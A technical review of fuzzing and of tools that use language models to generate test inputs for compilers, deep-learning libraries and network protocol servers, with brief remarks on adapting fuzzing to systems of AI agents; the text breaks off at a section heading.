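# Fuzzing Software with Language Models, and What Carries Over to Stress-Testing Systems of AI Agents

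## How fuzzing works and what carrying it over to agents would require

Fuzzing tests software automatically by generating many inputs, running a program on each and watching for failures. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the practice more precisely as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the expected inputs. The inputs need not be random, and not all need to be malformed, as long as they include some that the developers did not plan for. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all use fuzzing as part of their development work, and attackers use it to look for vulnerabilities.

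Since 2022, researchers have also built model-guided fuzzers, in which large language models write the test inputs or the tools that produce them. Classical fuzzers make their inputs by random changes, grammars or hand-written rules. Developers have meanwhile begun to build software out of language-model agents that send one another messages and call tools, and these systems need stress-testing too. How much of fuzzing applies to them depends on what fuzzing assumes about the software it tests. Those assumptions are easiest to see in ordinary programs, where they hold best.

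### The loop

Testers call the program they are examining the system under test, and one continuous fuzzing run with a fixed time or test budget a campaign. Most modern campaigns repeat the same six steps, often millions of times:

1. Choose a seed, which is a starting input from which the fuzzer makes variants. The first seeds are usually a few well-formed files that the tester supplies.
2. Mutate the seed. A mutation may flip some bits, add a small number to a few bytes, delete a block or splice in a piece of another seed.
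3. Run the system under test on the result. When the target is a library, this takes a harness (or fuzz driver), a small program that receives the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to the library's functions.
4. Read the feedback, which is usually a record of the code that the run reached.
5. Keep the new input as a further seed if it reached something new, and discard it otherwise.
6. Check the oracle, the rule that decides whether the run shows a failure, and save any input that fails.

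Steps 4 and 5 depend on coverage, the share of the system's code (or of some list of its behaviours) that the tests have exercised. Testers use coverage as a proxy for finding bugs because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. An earlier report that Manès and colleagues cite found that coverage and bug-finding were closely linked, and that 1% more code coverage went with finding 0.92% more of the bugs.

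American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made the scheme popular. It inserts a few instructions at every branch point of the target. Each block of code gets a random number, and whenever the program jumps from one block to the next, the inserted code combines the two numbers into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the count there. According to *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017), AFL keeps an input if it triggers a jump that no seed has triggered before, or triggers a familiar jump a markedly different number of times. An increase from one to two is enough, but an increase from 101 to 102 is not.

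AFL++, the community-maintained successor to AFL, works on the same principle, as does libFuzzer. Both accept a harness written as a function that takes an array of bytes and its length. libFuzzer calls this function repeatedly inside one process, which is faster than restarting the program for every input. But anything one call leaves in memory is still there for the next, so a crash may not recur when the tester runs the input alone.

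AFL is a grey-box fuzzer, which means it uses partial information about what happens inside the program. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program itself, usually through dynamic symbolic execution, which expresses the condition at each branch as a formula over the input and uses a solver to find an input that takes the other side. White-box inputs are much better targeted but take much more computation to produce, and Böhme and colleagues point out that if each test takes too long to produce, even the most effective technique does worse than blind guessing. They compared AFLFast, their improved version of AFL, with the symbolic executor KLEE on 50 programs. AFLFast covered 82% of the executable lines on average, against KLEE's 78%. KLEE reached six of nine known errors sooner, while AFLFast found five bugs that KLEE had not exposed.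 Language models involve the same trade-off, since generating an input with one takes far more computation than flipping a bit.

### Four bytes, one at a time

Böhme and colleagues use a toy program to show how much the kept seeds help. The program reads a four-character word and crashes if the word is "bad!". It checks the characters in order, each in its own branch, so it checks the second character only if the first is "b", the third only if the second is "a", and so on.

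A fuzzer that guesses whole four-byte words at random needs 256⁴ guesses on average, or about 4.3 billion, to find the right one, because each byte has 256 possible values and all four must be right at once.

Now suppose that the fuzzer keeps every input that reaches a new branch, and that each mutation picks one of the four bytes at random and gives it a random value. The chance of picking the right position is 1/4 and the chance of the right value is 1/256. Each mutation therefore has one chance in 1,024 of passing the next check, and the average wait is 1,024 tries. Once a word such as "bill" turns up, the fuzzer saves it and works from there. If a later mutation spoils the "b", the fuzzer discards that variant and still has the seed. The two totals compare like this:

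- guessing whole words: 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 ≈ 4.3 billion tries
- keeping each step: 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 = 4,096 tries

Feedback has turned a product into a sum.

The figure of 4,096 assumes that the fuzzer spends exactly the right effort on each seed, which no real fuzzer can work out in advance. If it makes 65,536 variants of every seed before moving on, which is how Böhme and colleagues model AFL's fixed schedule, it needs about 260,000 tries. That is still some 16,000 times fewer than guessing. AFLFast gets closer to the ideal by making few variants of each seed at first, making more each time the seed comes round again, and favouring seeds that follow rarely taken paths. Rare paths matter because, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), vulnerabilities often sit in error-handling and boundary code that normal inputs seldom reach.

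*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, runs a black-box and a grey-box fuzzer on the same toy program for 30,000 inputs each, starting from the word "good". The black-box fuzzer covers two statements and the grey-box fuzzer covers four. The grey-box fuzzer's saved seeds are "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". Each matches one more letter of "bad" than the one before, and the last is one comparison short of the crash. The earlier figure of 4,096 does not apply to this fuzzer, because its mutations also insert and delete characters, often several at a time, and it spreads its effort evenly over all seeds.

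The fuzzer's progress also depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compares all four bytes as a single 32-bit number, no branch marks a correct first byte, and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. Such "magic bytes" comparisons were long a weak point of grey-box fuzzers. *ROSA* (2025) describes two ways around them: rewriting the comparison as a chain of single-byte checks, or tracing which input bytes flow into it and copying the expected value into them. Coverage guidance therefore adds little unless the feedback registers partial progress.

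### What counts as a failure

A crash is the easiest oracle to use, because the operating system already raises a signal when a program touches memory it isn't allowed to access, and the fuzzer only has to catch that signal. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. If an overflow overwrites a pointer with an address that happens to be valid, the program may finish and return a wrong result.

Memory-error detectors close part of that gap. AddressSanitizer, the best-known, adds checks when the program is compiled. It keeps a separate record of which addresses are valid and aborts the program at a bad access, even one that would not have caused a crash. Manès and colleagues report that it has an average slowdown of 73% and catches many, but not all, unsafe accesses.

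Neither oracle helps when a program runs cleanly but gives the wrong answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) open *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* with such a case. The C compiler that shipped with one version of Ubuntu Linux compiled a three-line function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true. To catch such errors, they used differential testing, which involves compiling the same C program with several compilers, running each result and comparing the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

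The method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer, but the compilers must be deterministic and the test program must have exactly one correct meaning. The second condition is hard to meet in C. The 1999 language standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. If a test program includes any of these, two correct compilers can give different results, and the oracle then raises a false alarm.

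### Why random byte changes fail on C programs

Coverage guidance also requires the system to accept a fair share of the generated inputs as well formed. The share it accepts, called the validity rate, is very low when the fuzzer makes random byte changes to a C program. Only about 100 of the 256 values a byte can take are printable characters or white space, so three replacements in five insert a byte that is invalid in C outside comments and quoted text. Most of the rest break a keyword, a bracket or the name of a variable. The changes that survive, such as one digit for another, tend to be trivial. If one change in ten survived, a variant with five changes would survive once in 100,000 tries. The compiler's parser, which checks grammar, rejects nearly everything, so the optimiser behind it, where wrong-code bugs arise, goes untested.

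Binary formats have a milder form of the same problem. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program. A tenth of the paths it found were each exercised by between 1,000 and 100,000 test inputs, while 30% were exercised by only one. The most heavily exercised paths were often the ones that reject invalid files. Keeping inputs that reach new code as seeds does not solve this, because an input that fails in a new way also reaches new code. The seed pool gradually fills with invalid files, and mutating them mostly produces more invalid files.

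Regehr's *Levels of Fuzzing* describes seven levels of test input that McKeeman defined for C compilers. They start with random characters, followed by sequences of valid words, programs with correct syntax, programs with correct types, and three increasingly strict levels of conformity to the language standard. Each level is a strict subset of the one before it and exposes different flaws, and random bytes stay within the lowest levels.

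The classical improvement on mutation-based fuzzing, which alters example inputs, is generation-based fuzzing, which builds each input from scratch using a description of the format, typically a grammar. The standard example is Csmith, the tool that Yang and colleagues wrote for their compiler study. It builds a random C program piece by piece, drawing each construct from a table of probabilities and checking that it is legal at that point. It also works out which variables each pointer may refer to, and discards any fragment that could lead to undefined behaviour. The finished program prints a checksum of its variables, so that two compilers' results are easy to compare. Over three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler the team tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another.

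Making Csmith generate valid programs took a lot of work. It grew from an existing generator of about 1,600 lines to 40,000 lines, and it covered only a subset of C that left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory. Anyone testing a compiler for another language has to repeat much of that work.

Language models help fill this gap. A model that has read a great deal of code can write a program that mostly parses, without anyone supplying a grammar, and it can rewrite a whole loop where a classical mutation would flip a bit. In *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, a survey of 14 core works, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) see this combination of larger changes and an intact format as the advantage. One of the tools they cover, Fuzz4All, handles six input languages with the same pair of models. Unlike Csmith, however, a language model does not systematically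 avoid undefined behaviour, so its programs may compile and still have no single correct meaning, which is enough to invalidate a differential test.

### The same parts for agents

A fuzzer needs a space of inputs, a notion of validity, feedback, an oracle, and runs that are fast and repeatable. Carrying fuzzing over to agents that act on one another would require a counterpart to each. The inputs could be the opening task and perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the agents, their messages, their tools or their surroundings. The choice will differ between a multi-agent application, where a few agents with set roles cooperate on a task, and an agent population, where many agents with possibly different owners and goals share an environment. Validity needs a new definition, because a language model accepts almost any text and no parser rejects bad input. Perhaps a valid test is one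 that could arise in real use, but it is unclear who or what would decide that. Code coverage looks like poor feedback, because the same few hundred lines of message-passing code may run whether the agents cooperate or deceive one another. A tester would want some measure of new behaviour instead. Finding an oracle is also difficult, because a group of agents can fail badly without anything crashing, and differential testing requires deterministic systems with one right answer. Repeatability may be the hardest to replace. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026), a practitioners' guide, treats different paths on different runs of the same input as a defect in the target, and recommends finding the unstable code and, if necessary, removing it. Agents that sample their words at random are unstable by design. Each run also takes many calls to a model, whereas the toy program processed 30,000 inputs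 in about a third of a second.

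## Having the model write every test: compilers and deep-learning libraries

The most direct way to use a language model in fuzzing is to have it write or edit every input. An early target for this approach was software that takes programs as input, where random byte changes work worst. The tools' developers reported their own results, mostly between 2022 and 2024. Later comparisons, including one with a classical fuzzer called Kitten, led to different conclusions.

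### Programs that call PyTorch and TensorFlow

PyTorch and TensorFlow are libraries for building neural networks. A test for them is a short Python program that calls their functions. The program has to be valid Python and pass each function arrays of numbers (tensors) whose shapes fit together. Python doesn't declare types in advance, so a fuzzer can't get these rules directly from the code. Some earlier fuzzers varied the arguments of one function at a time and missed bugs that only a combination of functions triggers. Others assembled whole neural networks, but only from a small set of functions.

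*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents TitanFuzz, a tool that relies on models having learned the rules from existing code, so nobody has to write them down. GitHub, a major source of training data for code models, holds more than 400,000 projects that use the two libraries. For each library function, OpenAI's code model Codex writes 25 short programs to serve as seeds. The prompt includes the function's signature from the documentation and tells Codex to import the library, generate input data and call the function, in that order.

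A smaller model, InCoder, does the mutation. TitanFuzz cuts a piece out of a seed, and InCoder fills the gap using the code on both sides. The piece may be the arguments of a call, the lines before or after the call, or the name of the function. Some kinds of cut work better for some functions, so TitanFuzz counts the valid new programs (S) and failures (F) from each kind, starting both counts at 1. Before each mutation, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(S, F) for every kind of cut and uses the kind with the highest draw. It usually picks kinds that have worked well, but a kind with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is still sometimes chosen.

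To choose which programs to mutate next, TitanFuzz scores each one as D + U − R. D is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each uses the result of the one before, U is the number of different library functions called, and R is the number of repeated calls with the same inputs. TitanFuzz computes all three from the program's text, so it doesn't need to measure which library code a test reached. Deng and colleagues also tried a simple coverage-guided version, which kept only programs that reached new code. In the same time, it generated 16% fewer PyTorch programs and covered 2% less code. They attributed this to the overhead of measuring coverage, which left less time for generation.

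TitanFuzz uses differential testing as its oracle. It runs each program on a CPU and on a GPU and compares all the variables, with some tolerance for rounding. In one PyTorch bug, the program takes the logarithm of some negative numbers, which gives "not a number" (NaN), and passes the result to a matrix function. The CPU's output correctly contains NaN, but the GPU's doesn't. The bug disappears if the program passes in the intermediate values directly, so a fuzzer that tests functions in isolation would miss it. The oracle also raises false alarms. For example, shifting a number's bits by a negative amount gives different results on the two processors, but the library's developers rejected that report because the result depends on the implementation.

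With one minute per function, TitanFuzz covered 21% of PyTorch's Python code and 40% of TensorFlow's. That was 51% and 30% more than DeepREL, the best earlier fuzzer, though TitanFuzz ran for about twice as long. But the seeds from Codex alone reached 19.9% and 38.4%, and on PyTorch they took no longer than DeepREL. The mutation stage nearly doubled the running time and raised coverage by only about 5%, so most of the gain came from having a model write whole programs. In longer runs, TitanFuzz found 65 bugs. The libraries' developers confirmed 53 of them, including 41 that were previously unknown, and ten of the confirmed bugs came from seeds that InCoder had not modified.

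### Asking for unusual programs

A model trained on GitHub code tends to write the kind of code that people put on GitHub, and developers all over the world already run such code every day. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, saw this as the weakness of TitanFuzz and built FuzzGPT to produce stranger programs. They searched the two libraries' public bug reports and fixes for code that had triggered a bug, which gave them 1,750 snippets for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow. FuzzGPT uses these in three ways:

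- Few-shot prompting: Codex receives six old snippets, each with the name of a function and a short description of the bug. For a new function, it then writes a description of a possible bug, followed by a program meant to trigger it.
- Completion: Codex receives the opening lines of one old snippet, under a comment which claims that the code reveals a bug in the chosen function, and writes the rest.
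- Fine-tuning: the researchers train an open model, CodeGen, further on the whole collection for one library. The tuned model then writes programs without seeing any examples.

Each variant wrote 100 programs per function. A program counted as valid if it ran without an error and called the function it was supposed to test.

| Variant | Model | PyTorch: validity rate | PyTorch: lines covered | TensorFlow: validity rate | TensorFlow: lines covered |
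|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Codex | 27.4% | 35,426 | 17.4% | 146,487 |
| Completion | Codex | 5.9% | 38,284 | 2.0% | 126,193 |
| Fine-tuning | CodeGen | 27.7% | 36,463 | 12.3% | 125,832 |

All three covered more code than TitanFuzz, which had reached 23,823 lines of PyTorch and 107,685 of TensorFlow. Completion covered the most PyTorch code, even though only one in 17 of its programs worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reused lines, with their odd values and array shapes, already reach unusual parts of the library. On TensorFlow, where it had far fewer snippets to reuse, completion no longer covered the most code.

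In bug-finding runs with few-shot prompting, FuzzGPT found 76 bugs, and developers confirmed 49 as new. TitanFuzz could find only 11 of those 49 with the same oracles, and rerunning the old snippets exposed only two, so FuzzGPT did more than replay its examples. For one TensorFlow function, Codex first wrote the description "Buffer sharing issue when copying array from NumPy to TensorFlow", then a program that copied an array and changed the original. On the CPU, the copy changed too, and Google's security team confirmed this as a vulnerability.

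Asking a model for strange programs worked much less well. When Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ordinary example programs for 50 PyTorch functions, 55% of the programs were valid and coverage was 20,454 lines. When they asked for programs that used the function "in a very strange way", 36% were valid and coverage fell slightly. The best of five such wordings raised coverage by 3%. The comparison with the bug collection is loose because ChatGPT is a different model from Codex, but it suggests that concrete past failures guide a model better than a general request for strangeness. If that also holds for agents, a file of past incidents would be a better starting point for a tester than an instruction to be adversarial.

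### Fuzz4All

The prompts and mutation patterns of TitanFuzz only suit deep-learning libraries. Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz4All*, wanted a fuzzer for any system that takes a programming or formal language as input. The user supplies documents about the system (a manual, example code or a specification) and an oracle, and Fuzz4All works in two stages. The first turns the documents into a prompt:

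1. GPT-4 receives the documents and an instruction to summarise concisely what the target does and how to use it. For the first summary it always picks the most likely next word.
2. GPT-4 writes three more summaries with some randomness in its word choice, so that they differ.
3. StarCoder, a smaller open model for code, writes 30 programs from each of the four summaries.
4. Fuzz4All passes the programs to the system under test and counts, for each summary, how many were valid and different from one another. The summary with the highest count becomes the prompt for the campaign.

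This stage takes 2.3 minutes on average. For a feature new in the 2023 version of C++, GPT-4 cut a reference page of 498 words to a prompt of 214. The division of labour keeps the cost down, since the expensive model writes only four summaries and the cheaper one writes all the programs. The second stage is the fuzzing loop:

1. StarCoder writes a first batch of programs from the prompt and an instruction to create something new.
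2. Fuzz4All runs the batch through the system, and the oracle checks for failures.
3. Fuzz4All picks a valid program at random from the previous batch as an example. It also picks one of three instructions at random: write a new program, mutate the example, or write a program with the same meaning as the example.
4. StarCoder receives the prompt, the example and the instruction together, and writes the next batch. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the time runs out.

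The example serves as a seed and the instruction as a mutation rule. Unlike AFL, Fuzz4All doesn't track coverage, the record of which code a program reached. Its only feedback is whether the system accepted the program. The same loop could run on agents without measuring coverage, but someone would first have to define a valid test.

Fuzz4All's two stages take 872 lines of code, whereas Xia and colleagues put Csmith at more than 80,000. They tested Fuzz4All on nine systems in six languages: GCC and Clang for C, their C++ counterparts, the solvers Z3 and CVC5 for logical formulas, the Go toolchain, the Java compiler and the quantum computing platform Qiskit. They compared its coverage with that of classical fuzzers on one system per language, running each 24-hour campaign five times.

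| System | Best classical fuzzer | Its programs | Its validity rate | Fuzz4All's programs | Fuzz4All's validity rate | Fuzz4All's gain in lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | GrayC | 104,326 | 96% | 44,324 | 37% | 18.8% |
| G++ (C++) | YARPGen | 255,581 | 100% | 26,365 | 41% | 26.5% |
| CVC5 (formulas) | TypeFuzz | 43,001 | 93% | 36,054 | 48% | 24.9% |
| Go | go-fuzz | 20,002 | 100% | 22,817 | 23% | 13.7% |
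| Java compiler | Hephaestus | 728,217 | 57% | 31,967 | 49% | 60.9% |
| Qiskit | MorphQ | 38,474 | 100% | 33,454 | 25% | 75.6% |

Fuzz4All covered more code on all six systems, by 36.8% on average, and every difference was statistically significant. Java and Qiskit pull the average up, and the gain on the other four was between 14% and 27%. By the end of the day, Fuzz4All was still reaching new code, while the classical fuzzers had mostly stopped. But Fuzz4All was slow, producing about one program every two seconds on GCC. On the Java compiler, Hephaestus wrote 23 programs for each one Fuzz4All wrote. Later tools such as LegoFuzz avoid much of this slowdown by rarely calling the model.

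A user can also direct Fuzz4All at one feature by supplying only that feature's documentation. On average, 83% of the programs it then generated used the feature. In general campaigns, only 4% of the C programs used the keyword "typedef", and none of the Qiskit programs used any of the three recent features that Xia and colleagues tried. But the targeted campaigns on C covered about a third less code than the general one.

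Fuzz4All found 98 bugs in the newest development builds of the nine systems. Developers confirmed 64 as new and another 26 as real but already known. More than half of the 98 were in GCC and Clang. The oracle for the compilers was a crash of the compiler itself, which avoids the problem of undefined behaviour because a compiler shouldn't crash on any program, however meaningless. But this oracle can't detect a compiler that silently produces wrong code, which is the kind of bug Csmith's careful programs are designed to expose. The comparison therefore leaves out what Csmith does best. Xia and colleagues also compared Fuzz4All with the classical fuzzers only on coverage, so there is no count of bugs found by the classical fuzzers to compare with the 98.

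### How fewer valid programs can cover more code

Fuzz4All wrote about 16,500 valid C programs for GCC. Csmith wrote almost four times as many in the same time, but Fuzz4All covered 78% more of the compiler.

The validity rate is an average over programs, while coverage is a total for the whole set, with each line counted once however many programs run it. Imagine a compiler with ten features, each handled by its own 1,000 lines of code. A generator that writes 1,000 valid programs using the same four features covers 4,000 lines. If a model writes 30 programs, each using one feature chosen at random, and only 12 are valid, those 12 will on average cover about seven features, or 7,000 lines. Csmith is like the first generator, because its near-perfect validity comes partly from leaving out parts of C that are hard to get right. One of the GCC crashes that Fuzz4All found involved "noexcept",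 a C++ keyword that the earlier fuzzers don't support.

Programs that the compiler rejects still test parts of it. A compiler checks grammar before types, so a program with a type error exercises both the parser and the code that reports errors. Some programs are rejected for minor faults. Go, for example, rejects any program that declares a variable without using it, which helps explain the 23% in the table. One Clang crash came from an invalid program with an odd function declaration, which a fuzzer that writes only valid code would never have tried.

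The variety of the valid programs probably contributes more to coverage than the rejected programs do. Xia and colleagues give a single coverage figure for each fuzzer, without separating valid programs from rejected ones, but results from two other tools allow a rough check. In a test of TitanFuzz on 100 PyTorch functions, more than 60% of the programs failed, and including them raised coverage by only 3%. For CovRL, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, about half the programs for Google's V8 engine contained errors, and including them raised coverage by 5%. Rejected programs could add more coverage for C++, because a C++ compiler has a lot of code for checking and explaining errors.

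Xia and colleagues also removed parts of Fuzz4All one at a time, with 10,000 programs per run and four repeats. Their results for C show the same split between validity and coverage:

- with no documentation in the prompt, 43% of programs were valid and they covered 127,261 lines
- with the raw documentation, 34% were valid and they covered 137,204 lines
- with GPT-4's summary, 39% were valid and they covered 182,530 lines

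Without documentation, StarCoder writes simple programs that compile but test little. This exposes a weakness in how Fuzz4All chooses its prompt, which is to pick the summary that yields the most valid programs. In all six languages, an empty prompt had a higher validity rate than the chosen summary but covered less code, so Fuzz4All would probably have picked the empty prompt if it had been a candidate. The rule seems to do no harm when the only candidates are four summaries of the same documents. But anyone who builds tests for agents this way should be wary of selecting prompts by how many of the tests run smoothly.

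Removing the example program from the loop reduced coverage by 21% on C but by less than 3% on each of the other five languages. The instructions to mutate the example or preserve its meaning increased coverage by 1.6% to 3.7%, depending on the language. Mutation brought TitanFuzz a similarly modest gain.

### Training the model to mutate

The tools so far mostly use off-the-shelf models and steer them through the prompt. The alternative is to fine-tune the model for fuzzing. To show why this might help, Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *CovRL*, first replaced AFL's random mutations with those of an off-the-shelf code model and ran it on JavaScript engines. The error rate fell, as expected, but in some cases so did coverage, by 12–16% on V8 compared with random mutation. They suspect that the model produced too few of the unusual inputs AFL relies on, because it filled each gap with whatever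 usually goes there, while a random mutator puts in anything.

CovRL trains the surprises back in. It hides parts of a JavaScript program, and a small model of 220 million parameters fills them in. The engine runs the result, and the outcome becomes a reward for the model:

- −1 for a syntax error
- −0.5 for an error when the program runs, such as using a variable that doesn't exist
- between 0.5 and 1 for a program that works, with more for reaching rarely visited code

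CovRL measures rarity with a formula that search engines use to give unusual words more weight. The weight of a location in the engine's code is proportional to log(N / (1 + d)), where N is the number of distinct locations the campaign has reached and d is the number of seeds that reached this one. If N is 10,000, a location reached by nine seeds gets log(1,000) ≈ 6.9, and one reached by 999 gets log(10) ≈ 2.3, so the rarer location counts three times as much. CovRL adds up the weights of all the locations a program reached and compresses the total into the range from 0.5 to 1. Earlier systems rewarded a program for the share of all known code that it covered, so a program could score well by running a lot of familiar code.

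With these numbers, turning a run-time error into a working program raises the reward by at least 1, while reaching rare code adds at most 0.5. The reward therefore favors validity over novelty. CovRL compensates by training only on programs that reached something new. It retrains the model every two and a half hours, which takes about ten minutes.

Eom and colleagues ran CovRL and its competitors on four engines in 24-hour campaigns, repeated five times, with training time included in the 24 hours. CovRL covered more code than every competitor on all four engines. Its lead over the next best fuzzer was 69% on V8 but only 8% on Microsoft's ChakraCore. Between 49% and 59% of its programs still contained errors. In further week-long runs on eight engines, it found 48 bugs, 39 of them previously unknown.

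Both CovRL and the fuzzers before it work on text. In *LLAMAFUZZ*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2, a general model from 2023, to mutate binary files such as images as well as text. For each target, they collected about 10,000 pairs of files, each made up of a seed and a mutation of it that had reached new code, run familiar code a different number of times or caused a crash. They converted binary files to hexadecimal so the model could read them as text, then trained it to produce the mutation from the seed, which took about six hours per target. In one example, this training helped the model preserve the format of a PNG image. Every PNG file starts with the same eight bytes. AFL changed the first of them, which made the file invalid, while Llama 2 left them alone and altered a later field.

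LLAMAFUZZ uses the model for only some of its inputs. AFL++ keeps mutating files on the CPU while the model produces others on the GPU, and the fuzzer takes the model's files first whenever some are ready. AFL++ therefore never waits for the model. Because everything else is the same, comparing LLAMAFUZZ with plain AFL++ shows what the model adds.

LLAMAFUZZ found barely more bugs than AFL++. Zhang and colleagues compared them on Magma, a benchmark that puts 138 known bugs back into nine real software projects so that testers can tell exactly which ones a fuzzer triggers. LLAMAFUZZ triggered 47 and AFL++ triggered 46, with 43 in common. LLAMAFUZZ was clearly faster on 29 of the shared bugs.

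The coverage results on a separate set of 15 targets look better but are uneven. The gain was 77% on a tool that copies compiled programs and about zero on several video decoders. Zhang and colleagues report a significant improvement on 11 of the 15, although only nine of the p-values they list are below their threshold of 0.05. To check whether the model was just reproducing files from its training data, they gave AFL++ some of those files as extra seeds. The seeds improved AFL++'s results on most of the nine targets tested, but AFL++ overtook LLAMAFUZZ on only one, so memorised files can explain at most part of the gain.

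### Prompting or fine-tuning

FuzzGPT gives the most direct comparison of fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, since both start from the same old bugs. The fine-tuned model covered 3% more than few-shot prompting on PyTorch and 14% less on TensorFlow. But the fine-tuned model was CodeGen and the prompted one was the larger Codex, so the figures reflect the difference in models as well as methods. It still counts in favour of fine-tuning that the smaller model covered nearly as much as the larger one.

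LLAMAFUZZ separates the two effects better, because Zhang and colleagues ran the same models with and without fine-tuning on three targets. The average numbers of branches covered were:

| Target | AFL++ alone | Llama 2, untuned | Llama 2, tuned | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm (symbol lister) | 9,017 | 10,247 | 13,958 | 12,711 | 14,423 |
| grok (image decoder) | 2,313 | 3,023 | 3,750 | 3,761 | 4,028 |
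| kamailio (message parser) | 2,692 | 3,491 | 3,743 | 3,634 | 3,821 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case. For Llama 2, it accounts for three quarters of the total gain over AFL++ on nm but only a quarter on kamailio, whose messages are text. This fits the idea that fine-tuning matters most for formats that rarely appear written out in a general model's training data. Fine-tuning also mattered less for the newer model. On nm, it raised coverage by 36% for Llama 2 and 13% for Llama 3, and on grok the untuned Llama 3 matched the tuned Llama 2. These are only three targets, but if the pattern holds, the next general model may provide the same advantage as fine-tuning a current model for each system. Prompting is also faster to adapt when the system changes, since the tester only has to replace the documentation.

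## Having the model supply message formats, message order and calling code: protocols and libraries

Unlike a compiler, which handles each test program independently, a network server keeps track of what a client has already sent. The same message can start a video, change nothing or produce an error, depending on what came before it. Many library functions likewise work only after the caller has used other functions to set something up. A fuzzer for servers or libraries therefore has to get the order of messages or calls right, as well as their format. Researchers have usually had the model supply these rules and left most of the mutation to a classical fuzzer.

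### Why servers are hard to fuzz

Video players use the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP) to control a stream. A session starts in the INIT state. A SETUP request moves the server to the READY state, and a PLAY request then moves it to the PLAY state, in which it streams the video. The server rejects a PLAY request that arrives before SETUP. It also assigns a session number, which the client has to repeat in later requests. To test how a server pauses a video, a fuzzer therefore has to send a valid SETUP, a valid PLAY with the right number and then a PAUSE.

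The RTSP standard sets out these rules in 92 pages of English prose, which a classical fuzzer can't use. Most recent protocol fuzzers instead use recordings of real sessions between a client and a server as seeds. The recorded messages already have the right format and order, and small mutations often leave both mostly intact.

AFLNet, an extension of AFL for servers, is one of the most popular of these fuzzers. It needs some way to tell which state the server is in, and it uses the response codes in the server's replies, such as "200 OK", as a stand-in. Each round goes as follows:

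1. AFLNet picks a state it has already observed and a seed session that reaches it.
2. It splits the session into the messages that lead to the state, the messages to mutate and the rest.
3. It mutates the middle part and sends the whole session to the server.
4. It reads the response codes and adds any new state, or new transition between states, to its map of the server.
5. It keeps the session as a seed if the session reached new code or extended the map.

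The size of this map is the fuzzer's state coverage. This measure is rough because different states can produce the same response code. For example, an RTSP server answers both a successful SETUP and a successful PLAY with 200.

### ChatAFL

AFLNet depends heavily on the message types in its recordings. The recorded sessions for Live555, an RTSP server, contain only four of the ten request types. Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, looked at the sessions that AFLNet and a similar fuzzer, NSFuzz, had generated from them and found none of the other six. Their own tool, ChatAFL, adds a language model to AFLNet in three places:

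- Message grammars: before the campaign, ChatAFL asks the model for a template of every request type, with fixed keywords and gaps for the values. It asks several times and keeps the majority answer. Most of its mutations then change only the values, though it still makes some random changes to reach corner cases.
- Richer seeds: ChatAFL compares the templates with the recorded sessions to see which request types are missing. It then has the model insert two missing types at a time into a recorded session, in the places where they belong.
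- The next message: if 512 sessions in a row reach nothing new, which takes about ten minutes, ChatAFL shows the model the exchange so far and asks for a request that would move the server to another state.

Meng and colleagues tested each use on Live555 with GPT-3.5. Across 50 answers, the model listed each of the ten request types at least 42 times. Two of the researchers had spent eight hours extracting templates from the standard by hand, and the model's templates for nine of the types always matched theirs. For the tenth, PLAY, the model left out an optional field in 15 of the 50 answers.

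They then had the model write 100 requests and insert them into sessions. It put 99 in a suitable place, but the server accepted only 55%. Another 20% were for features that Live555 doesn't have. The rest had the wrong session number, and the server accepted them once the researchers had put in the correct one, which the model couldn't have known. When the model was asked to propose the next message, 69% to 89% of its suggestions changed the server's state, depending on the starting state.

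In full campaigns on the text-based protocols in ProFuzzBench, a standard benchmark, ChatAFL covered 48% more state transitions, 30% more states and 6% more code than AFLNet. Its lead over NSFuzz was about the same. ChatAFL found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, while AFLNet found three and NSFuzz found four.

Most of ChatAFL's speedup came from the grammars and richer seeds prepared before the fuzzing campaign. With the grammars alone, it reached AFLNet's 24-hour code coverage 2.0 times as fast as AFLNet did. Adding the seeds raised this to 4.6 times, and also prompting the model for next messages during the campaign raised it to 6.1 times.

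The way these fuzzers count states may help explain why 48% more transitions came with only 6% more code. Maklad, Wael and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFuzz*, ran both fuzzers on Live555 three times. On average, AFLNet counted 10 states and ChatAFL 14, but the RTSP standard defines only four, so the extra "states" are probably different response codes. The number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states, from 100 for 10 states to 196 for 14. ChatAFL recorded 90% more transitions than AFLNet in these runs but covered only 2% more branches.

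Much of the gain in state coverage therefore likely comes from running familiar code in a new order. A gain in state coverage means little on its own, but new orders can still be worth testing because some bugs appear only in a certain order, and ChatAFL did find more vulnerabilities.

### Other sources of the rules

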